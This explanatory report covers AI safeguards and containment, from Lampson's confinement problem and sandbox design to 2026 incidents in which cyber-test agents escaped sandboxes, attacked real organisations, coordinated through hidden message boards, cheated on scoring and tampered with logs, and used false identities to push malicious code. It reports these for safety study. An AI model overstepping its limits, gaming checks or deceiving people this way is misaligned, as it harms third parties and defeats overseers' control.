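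Another reason coding skill is hard to filter is that fixing security flaws takes much the same ability as exploiting them, an issue that also came up in the dispute over Claude Fable 5. Filtering therefore offers little protection against the kind of ability that worried Z.ai.

A user can also supply the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant summary. An agent with a search tool might find such a text itself. Adding circuit breakers made the models worse at using the summaries, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The researchers point out that someone with a search tool could read the source without the model's help. The model might still help someone who can find a paper but can't understand it.

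### How long do hosted safeguards matter?

A hosted model's safeguards lose much of their value once an open-weight model can do the same things. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute compared the hacking abilities of the two kinds of model. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best hosted models from four months earlier. It was further behind in a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, where it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. In 2025 the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

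CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier.

At this pace, someone refused by a hosted model may be able to get similar help elsewhere about half a year later. The institute met few refusals from the open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals. Open-weight models were also cheaper. One long run of the network attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

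The lag may change. In April 2026 two hosted models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had recorded. At a lag of four to seven months, open-weight models would have matched them between August and November. The July results are too early to show whether that happened, and they cover only hacking, so the lag in biology could be quite different.

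Defenders can use the best hosted models during those months to find and repair flaws. But the delay has to be renewed with each new hosted model, because it may have dangerous abilities that no open-weight model has yet matched.

### The case for openness

Open-weight models have benefits that hosted ones can't fully provide. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient records to another company. The developer can't change or withdraw the hospital's copy, whereas users of Claude Fable 5 lost access when Anthropic withdrew it in June 2026. O'Brien and colleagues add that open models help prevent a few companies from holding all the power over AI.

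Open weights also help independent researchers study safeguards. Arditi and colleagues needed access to the weights to find the direction that controls refusal, and the UK AI Security Institute uses open-weight models in some of its safety research. O'Brien and colleagues released their models trained on filtered data so that others could examine how missing knowledge differs from hidden knowledge. Bengio and colleagues report that companies with hosted models often adopt safety techniques developed on open-weight ones.

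The main argument against releasing a model's weights is that release cannot be undone. Its strength depends on which models are already available. A model no more capable than existing open-weight ones adds little danger and can still be useful for research. The decision is much harder for the first open-weight model with a particular dangerous ability.

To know which case applies, a developer has to test the model with its safeguards removed, since that is the version an attacker would use. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public disclosures that developers of open-weight models were doing this comprehensively. Meta, for example, generally did not publish figures on the dangerous abilities of its Llama models.

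## How is an AI system contained, and what can containment guarantee?

A developer who tests a model with its refusals removed needs to contain it so that the effects of a harmful action can't spread. But a useful system has to take in information and send some back, and any output can carry more information than its users intended.

### The confinement problem

This difficulty is older than modern AI. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. Suppose a woman uses a tax program written by a stranger. The program needs her income, which its author has no need to see. The computer can easily stop the program from opening her other files, but it is harder to stop it from passing on her income, and she would probably never find out if it did.

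Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds:

- storage, such as a file that the program writes and its author later reads;
- legitimate channels, such as the bill. If the program charges £20.37, the last two digits could stand for her income bracket;
- covert channels, which nobody designed to carry information. For example, the program could work harder at some moments than others, and another program on the same computer could notice the changes in speed.

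A covert channel can be very slow and still do damage. At one bit per second, it could leak a 256-bit encryption key in a little over four minutes.

Total isolation would stop every leak, but Lampson called it "quite impractical", because even reading from a disk involves the operating system. He proposed trusting the operating system and making it control each remaining channel. For example, the customer could fix the bill in advance, and the operating system could slow the program to a set pace. He warned that this might take a lot of computing resources, and suggested that some customers might prefer to accept a small leak and limit its rate. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that closing covert channels seemed to carry an "unreasonable performance penalty", although the other two kinds of channel could be closed with little effect on performance.

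### Boxing a very capable AI

Researchers have long debated whether a "box", meaning sealed hardware with a narrow link to the outside, could contain an AI system more intelligent than people. The people who read the system's output are also a channel to the outside, because they can act there and the system may be able to influence them.

In 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tested this with two role-playing games. He played the AI, and in each game a volunteer who believed in AI boxing played a gatekeeper who could release it. They talked in a private chat for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could refuse for any reason but had to keep talking. If Yudkowsky failed, he would pay $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. He persuaded both gatekeepers to let him out.

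He has never published the conversations, and he calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Other people have since had mixed results. Tuxedage reported success in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, but *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes losing to a gatekeeper who found the game dull. A reader of the second account pointed out that a real operator could think about a request overnight and ask colleagues, which the game doesn't allow. The games show that a person can persuade at least some confident gatekeepers to release the AI, but they don't show how often a capable AI would succeed against a trained team.

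A contained AI might affect the outside world through its answers alone, without persuading anyone to release it. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed an "Oracle AI", which acts only by answering questions, and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted system but would still be potentially dangerous. For example, if a company asks an Oracle for a drug design and then manufactures the drug, the company has carried out the AI's plan even though the AI remains contained.

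Limiting how much information an AI can send reduces its influence. Roman Yampolskiy proposed allowing only yes-or-no answers. Twenty such answers carry 20 bits, enough to pick out one of about a million messages but far too little for a persuasive speech or a computer program. The operators would also have to control when each answer arrives, because the delay could carry information too. The 20-bit limit also rules out useful work, such as writing software or explaining a proof. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who thought a truly leakproof system "impossible, or at least pointless".

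In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy proposed containing an AI system with several overlapping barriers, with alarms that would let developers shut it down before it got through them all. They pointed out that the container has to be strong enough for a system much more capable than developers expect, because developers run tests to find out how capable the system is. They argued that past some level of ability, an untrusted system shouldn't hold conversations with people, and that at a still higher level developers should handle even its log files with great care.

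### The parts of a modern sandbox

Most sandboxes for today's agents start with a process container. The operating system shows the agent only selected files and programs, and limits how much memory and processor time it can use. But the container and everything else on the computer share a kernel, the core of the operating system that controls the hardware. A flaw in the kernel could expose the whole machine. Babcock and colleagues noted that researchers were still finding flaws in this kind of sandbox.

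A virtual machine provides stronger separation because it gives the agent a simulated computer with its own kernel. An agent that took over that kernel would still control only the simulated computer. The protection depends on the physical processor and on the hypervisor, the software that runs the simulation. Hypervisors have also had flaws. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues were also concerned about graphics chips, which AI systems use heavily, because the chips shared memory with the host computer and lacked the processor's protections.

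Neither barrier stops an agent from sending data through an open network connection. *Network and Resource Isolation in AI Sandboxes* (munamwasi, jubos and masterfung) recommends blocking all connections by default and allowing only the destinations and protocols that the task requires. A sandbox cut off from the public internet may still have access to a database on the company's own network, so Aident AI's *How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation* recommends testing internet access and private addresses separately. Network limits depend on the software that enforces them and on every destination they allow.

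An air gap removes the network connection, but it doesn't protect the test records from tampering. Babcock and colleagues also warn that developers may create unintended connections to work around technical problems.

File and credential limits determine what the agent can read and what it can do in someone else's name. An online service usually identifies a customer by a secret key, which a developer can keep outside the sandbox. *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment in which the UK AI Security Institute gave the coding agent OpenClaw only dummy keys and sent its requests to language models through a proxy, an intermediary program. An agent that never holds the real key can't steal it, but it can still misuse the service if the proxy forwards harmful requests.

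The last part is a log of the agent's actions and a way to stop the agent. These can keep a small failure from becoming a large one, though they don't block anything by themselves. According to Babcock and colleagues, the system shouldn't control its own logs, and it shouldn't be able to remove its automatic shutdown triggers or inspect them in detail. Both measures work only if a person or program detects the problem in time. Stopping an agent also doesn't undo its earlier actions, such as sending an email.

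### Tools, host and network

Developers can adjust the strength of each limit to suit the task. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, which the UK AI Security Institute built for testing agents and released publicly, treats isolation as three separate choices. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model can use and whether it can run code. Host isolation stops the model from taking over the computer that runs the sandbox. Network isolation controls its contact with other systems, including the internet.

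A test of whether an agent can find facts online might give it a web browser and an internet connection but no way to run code. A hacking test might give the agent a full set of tools inside a virtual machine and a simulated company network to attack, but no internet connection. The toolkit has plugins for ordinary containers, larger groups of containers and, for high-risk tests, virtual machines.

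The model runs outside the sandbox. When it issues a command, Inspect, the institute's testing software, sends the command into the sandbox and returns the result. The sandbox contains the model's actions, but Inspect controls which actions are allowed, so containment depends on both. The institute acknowledges that a future agent might try to attack Inspect from inside the sandbox, and says it is working on defences. For now, its main concern is that agents will damage computers by accident.

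### A coding agent that needs a package

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to add charts to a company's private accounting software. The agent works on a copy of the code in a sandbox with no network connection. It finds that it needs a charting package, which is ready-made software that other people have published. The programmer can give the agent more access in several ways.

| Access | What the agent can now do | What else comes within reach |
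|---|---|---|
| Nothing outside the sandbox | Edit and test the existing code | Only the copy of the project |
| Packages the company has already checked | Install common tools | Any harmful code the checkers missed |
| A public package library, through a proxy | Install almost anything | Strangers' code, and an outside server that receives the agent's requests |
| The open internet | Read manuals and ask for help | Prompt injections on any page, and any server that accepts data |
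| A key to the company's code store | Submit the finished work | Colleagues' computers and, eventually, customers' |

Every row makes the agent more useful but also adds people and programs that the company has to trust. Even a request to download a package is a message, because the agent chooses what to ask for. It is a legitimate channel in Lampson's sense, like the bill for the tax program.

The danger also depends on how permissions combine. An agent can leak private code only if it has access to both the code and a network. The programmer could therefore download packages in a sandbox that has a connection but no private files, then move them to another that has the files but no connection. A malicious package could still ruin the copy of the project there, but it couldn't send the copy to anyone. The drawback is that someone has to repeat the process if the agent needs a different package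 partway through the task.

Babcock and colleagues sort containment measures into light, medium and heavy. Light measures require little more of developers than learning to use a software library. Medium ones noticeably affect the system's performance or slow down development, and heavy ones severely limit its usefulness. They thought light measures were enough for the research of 2016, but unlikely to be enough for systems that could improve themselves. A company under pressure to finish a project will be tempted to choose the lightest measure available, however capable the agent is.

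If the programmer approves the code after a quick glance, it will run on the company's computers without the sandbox's limits. A careful review before release is therefore part of containing the agent.

### Can a program decide what is harmful?

An ideal container would let every harmless action through and block every harmful one. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that no such container is possible for a system that can run any program. Their proof has four steps:

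1. Suppose there is a program, Harm, that can examine any program and its input and always determine correctly whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm only if T eventually finishes. If T runs forever, the harmful step never comes.
4. Harm's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether T finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work this out for every T and I, so Harm can't exist.

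The proof is sound, but it applies only to a judge that must be right about every possible program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), points out that engineers only need to reason about particular programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, for example, is easy to predict. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

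CSER adds that developers could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. This is less helpful for a coding agent, which has to write and run whatever programs the task requires, but developers can verify the container instead of the agent.

This is possible because a container can be stricter than the ideal one. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if a control strategy blocks it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A sandbox with no network connection fails that definition because it blocks all messages, harmless or harmful, without distinguishing between them. To verify it, engineers need to show only that the sandbox lets no message out, and they can do this without predicting what the agent will do.

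Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that verification can help with superintelligence, because it works only for restricted programs and inputs, while a system meant to help with epidemics or climate change would need information about the whole world. This objection has little force for a sealed system. It is strong for a useful one, which needs a way to send messages out, because someone has to judge those messages and no judge can be right about every program. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods could make the error rate very small, though never zero.

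In an earlier version of the paper, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) observed that people already run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety and are confident in practice that nothing terrible will happen. They thought it was unclear whether the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. A very capable system might search for the rare case its designers overlooked, which an ordinary program doesn't do.

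### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification starts with a specification, an exact mathematical statement of what a program should do, and a model of the computer the program runs on. A proof then shows that the program meets the specification for every input the model allows, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tries.

The best-known example for containment is seL4, a very small kernel designed to keep the programs on a computer apart. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. The proof shows that the kernel's code does what its specification requires, so a sandbox built on it avoids a major weakness of ordinary containers. The original proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler (which turns C into machine instructions) and the start-up code worked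 correctly. Later proofs covered the separation between programs, but not leaks through timing, which are among the covert channels that Lampson and Lipner found hard to close.

Most sandboxes don't run on seL4. They commonly use Linux, whose kernel has tens of millions of lines of code. Verifying that by hand would take far too much work at seL4's rate of 20 person-years for 8,700 lines. AI is changing how much of that work people have to do. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains why people can trust a proof written by a language model even if the model makes mistakes. A small program checks every step and rejects an invalid proof, and the model then tries again.

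In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 widely used software libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs apply to the compiled code, the machine instructions that run, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. The proofs average about 1.5 million lines per library.

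This is a large increase in scale, but the guarantee is narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 specific test programs and inputs under 64 MB. Within those limits, the programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs don't establish that a library gives correct answers, or that other programs use it safely. They also rely on models of Linux and of RISC-V, a processor family much less common than the x86 chips in most servers.

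On 30 October the security company Zellic and its partner V12 announced a proof covering a complete x86 program running on Linux, which they believe is the first of its kind to be published. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, notes that x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V. Neither project verified a whole sandbox, but removing memory errors from the libraries a sandbox uses would make it stronger, because these errors are a common way for software to lose control of untrusted data.

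A proof can also be correct while the software that the verified program relies on fails. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes tested a version of zlib, a file compression program, that had been verified using the language Lean. The blogger found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that the program needs in order to run, which the proof had not covered.

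Proofs are getting easier to produce, and Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the hardest part of verification is now specifying what to prove and modelling the system. For the coding agent, engineers could specify exactly that data leaves the sandbox only through the package proxy, then try to prove that the software enforces this rule whatever the agent does. They have no comparable specification for "the charting code is safe to use", so the programmer still has to read the code.

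## How has containment held up in practice?

In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each found that AI agents in cybersecurity tests had acted against real people or organisations on the internet. These tests typically give an agent a simulated target and ask it to break in and find a hidden piece of text, called a flag. Testers often switch off some of the safeguards that ordinary users face, to learn the most a model could do for an attacker.

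### OpenAI: agents break out

OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 difficult hacking tasks. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but agents could install software through a package service on OpenAI's own network, much like the proxy in the earlier charting package example. According to OpenAI (2026), the models were less likely to refuse hacking requests and ran without the classifiers that protect its released products.

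On 8 July, agents got past the package service to the open internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, while looking for answers to their tasks. They ran code on 41 of its servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained access to some internal data, according to a technical report by OpenAI. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, The Decoder reports. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

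OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the escape to previously unknown flaws in the package service. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents found weaknesses the tests had missed. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some of it.

The sandboxes also failed to keep the agents apart. Agents working on separate tasks left messages for one another in the package service, which is a storage channel in Lampson's sense. They shared discoveries and divided up the work, so the group could do more than any one agent. Some agents refused to take part after reading the messages, and a few tried to stop the others.

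Most of the agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating, but they believed the scoring system would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

OpenAI missed several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff told the responders they didn't need to stop it. Agents then overloaded the package service, which failed on 4 July. The security team repaired it, tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

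OpenAI stopped the runs only after an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed that it had detected the intrusion. OpenAI's first public statement credited its own security team with discovering the activity and didn't mention the earlier warnings, which OpenAI disclosed in August.

OpenAI argues that safeguards it already used elsewhere would have made a great difference. In a later test, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software reduced the tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. The company also estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. Both findings benefit from hindsight, and an earlier warning in July might not have stopped the agents, since staff had let the run continue after the June alert.

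Two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) confirmed that agents had coordinated the attack over several days through an unauthorised message board. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July. They found a general way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the results, partly by attempting to tamper with logs. OpenAI chose the dates that counted as the incident, so the figure leaves out agents that used the earlier board in May and June.

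### Anthropic: a connection left open

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic had left the environments connected. The agents could therefore reach the internet without bypassing any barrier. Anthropic had switched off its usual classifiers and monitoring, but the models still had their safety training.

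Each incident involved a different model:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In four runs, it took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model went on to access more of that company's systems.
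- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and found the three incidents the next day. The earliest had happened in April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

In September, Anthropic raised the count to four incidents and seven runs. Its first search had missed a group of transcripts, including one from January in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real systems. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

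Anthropic also changed its explanation in the September assessment. In July, it had considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models' written reasoning described the real systems as part of a simulation. It later decided that it had relied too heavily on those descriptions. When researchers replayed parts of Mythos 5's run with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness.

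In July, Anthropic noted that its newest model was the only one to stop when it recognised a real target. But when researchers reran that model from various points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack, so the original decision to stop may have been due to chance.

Anthropic is probably right that a properly sealed environment would have prevented all four incidents. But the open connection doesn't explain why a model would attack a company when it had good evidence that the company was real. METR agreed to investigate for at least eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and staff. METR also separately reviewed Anthropic's risk report and judged Anthropic's monitoring to be weaker than public evidence suggested.

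Meta disclosed a similar case in August, in which an outside testing company's mistake gave a model internet access and the model hacked another organisation's system, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

### AISI: internet access granted on purpose

AISI had seven models attack two simulated networks, in 122 runs, to compare the networks. It gave the models internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

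In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It created several false identities to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same task, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

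AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being careful.

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped all the runs and isolated the relevant machines within an hour, but the activity had begun on 25 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the test as it ran, so the activity went unnoticed until general security monitoring caught it.

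AISI correctly stresses that this was not a sandbox escape. The virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out. That is only partly reassuring, because the sandbox's design let the agents contact anyone on the internet and so didn't protect the maintainer.

AISI also planned a review by METR, but the two were still agreeing on its scope in August. GitHub, which hosts the open-source project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service.

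### How the causes differ

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access the testers intended | Software packages only | None | Open |
| Main failure of containment | Agents exploited unknown flaws | Testers left a connection open by mistake | Testers didn't expect agents to target real people |
| Safeguards against cyber misuse | Refusals reduced, classifiers off | Classifiers and monitoring off, safety training kept | Classifiers off |
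| Delay before detection | 11 days after agents regained internet access | Up to about seven months | About three days |

A stronger sandbox would have helped OpenAI most. Anthropic needed someone to check that the environment was sealed, which is much easier than building a stronger one. AISI needed to reconsider its decision to allow internet access, which it had judged acceptable for earlier, less capable models. Even a formally verified sandbox wouldn't have prevented the AISI incident, because its specification would have allowed that access.

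Many of the tasks across these tests were also impossible or seemed to be. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In at least two of Anthropic's incidents, Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target before it turned to real ones. Some of AISI's instructions mistakenly implied that the task had no permitted solution.

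An agent that can't succeed within the rules may look for a way around them, especially if training has rewarded it for doing so. Anthropic tested this by training a model on 80 tasks that were vulnerable to cheating. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in later simulations the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Before this training, the model did not behave as badly. Some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed, so impossible tasks don't fully explain the problem.

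### Why the rates can't be compared

Anthropic's figure, six runs in 141,006, is about 0.004%, and AISI's, 10 in 122, is about 8%. The two figures count different things, so they don't show that agents were nearly 2,000 times as likely to misbehave in AISI's test as in Anthropic's.

Anthropic counted only runs in which Claude gained unauthorised access to someone's systems, while AISI counted any action beyond the limits of the test, including failed attempts and messages to other agents. Most of the 19 actions AISI counted might not have met Anthropic's definition.

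The totals also cover different kinds of runs. Anthropic's 141,006 include every run in which Claude *could* have obtained internet access, across many kinds of test. AISI's runs all had access and involved the same kind of difficult task. To estimate how often Claude attacks real systems when it has a connection, Anthropic would need to divide by the number of runs that had one.

The runs were also not independent. Four of Anthropic's six involved the same scenario and company, and some of AISI's agents built on what earlier agents had left behind.

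Comparing models within AISI's test is fairer, but the result is still uncertain. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) included an unsanctioned action, compared with one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%). If what one Mythos 5 agent left behind encouraged several others to take such actions, the true difference could be smaller.

### Measuring the behaviour directly

Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, giving each the same opportunities to misbehave, and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

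This is a large improvement, but 3% is not negligible for a model that runs many thousands of times. At the same rate, Mythos 5.2 would go outside the sandbox in about 310 of 10,000 similar runs. The sandbox was easier to leave than a real one should be, so the figure measures how the model behaves in a weak container and doesn't estimate how often it would escape from a strong one.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the test in which Mythos 5 had uploaded the malicious package. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet.

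Models may also behave differently if they detect that they are being tested. Mythos 5.2 flagged possible tests more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. In the AISI experiment published in April 2026, the coding agent OpenClaw worked out from inside its sandbox which organisation was running it, even though AISI had hidden real credentials from it.

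Researchers have also built benchmarks that measure whether models can escape from sandboxes when told to, but these don't show whether a model would try without being asked.

Anthropic checked whether its new safeguards would have caught the incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour, and the cyber classifiers used with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. But monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards can repeat the model's mistakes. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's repeated descriptions of a simulation led them to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

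### Repairs and what they cost

After the July incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then gradually restored this work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold.

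OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident alone, according to Fortune (2026). The company had also found early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerous enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in its safety policy.

OpenAI separated risky work more strictly from the internet, so that one compromised service wouldn't be enough to let an agent out. It also extended automated monitoring to all training and tests involving tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the staff who responded on 27 June would have needed a good reason to let the run continue.

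More incidents came to light in September. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems. Australian authorities also learned that in June an OpenAI agent had bypassed restrictions on a government health statistics site.

On 20 September, an internal research model found a gap in the network controls and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

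Detection had therefore improved greatly since July, but the network controls and the shutdown had both failed. Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough. OpenAI paused training, testing and any other use of its most capable models with tools until 1 October.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and automatically stops a job if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Its strongest models continually test the containment. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that these models had found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. Finding such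 weaknesses in a planned test is much better than finding them in an incident, but they show that the environment was still vulnerable after it had been strengthened.

A central system can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, output also stops if the system itself fails, which should prevent a repeat of September's failed shutdown. If someone had ordered a halt as soon as they acknowledged that alert, the run could have ended about 19 minutes after the escape instead of nearly three hours. But the 35 seconds start only when a person or program decides to act, and in June staff saw the alert and decided not to intervene.

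Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and suspended some riskier training for several weeks. It then added a classifier that monitors agents during tests. If an agent tries to probe or leave the environment, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also searched its recent internal tests and found no cases of a model breaking through its sandbox, but it found configuration mistakes that models had used.

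Outside testers must now follow rules that address the causes of the July incidents. Test environments should have no internet access by default, and testers should verify this before each evaluation. They should also confirm that the task is solvable, and have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test. Testers should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than tell it that there is no internet. If the environment is connected after all, the instruction still applies, whereas a model that was told there is no internet might conclude that a real company is part of the exercise.

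In April, Anthropic began a company-wide effort that temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. The effort focused on the company's own systems and largely missed tests run by outside partners, where the incidents occurred.

AISI announced tighter controls on its simulated networks, monitoring that can block actions during a test, and checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. Testers will also have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. Limiting access may make some results less realistic, since real attackers can download tools and look up information. If a model fails a test in a sealed network, AISI will have to judge whether it would also have failed with internet access.

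## How much protection do several safeguards give together, and can tests prove it?

Since determined attackers can get past most safeguards, developers use several at once, an approach known as defence in depth. A request for help with a cyberattack might have to get past a classifier that checks requests, the model's refusal training and a classifier that checks answers. The extra layers help less if the same attacks beat all of them.

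### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose each of three layers misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 0.1% of attacks get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the same attacks get past every layer, 10% get through, and two of the layers add no protection.

Real attacks probably fall in between. Suppose 5% of attacks come from experts who can get past all three layers, and each layer independently misses 5.3% of the rest. Each layer still misses about 10% of all attacks, so testing the layers separately would give the same results as before. But about 5% of attacks now get through all three, 50 times as many as the independent calculation predicts. A developer can discover this only by testing the layers together, because the third layer's miss rate matters only for attacks that have already got past the other two.

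Adding layers can stop more attacks, but it can also block more harmless requests. If each layer wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests and the errors are independent, three layers together block 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. If all three layers make the same mistakes, they block only 1%. A developer can reduce false alarms by requiring two layers to agree before blocking a request, but more attacks then get through. The table assumes independent errors.

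| Arrangement | Attacks let through | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 10% | 1% |
| Three layers, any one can block | 0.1% | 3% |
| Three layers, two must agree to block | 2.8% | 0.03% |

### Do real layers fail together?

Anthropic's tests of its original classifiers offer some evidence of how much protection safeguards give together. About 16% of skilled testers' prompts got harmful answers from an unprotected model. Adding refusal training, a request classifier and an answer classifier cut that share to 0.5%, so the three layers stopped about 97% of the prompts that would otherwise have worked.

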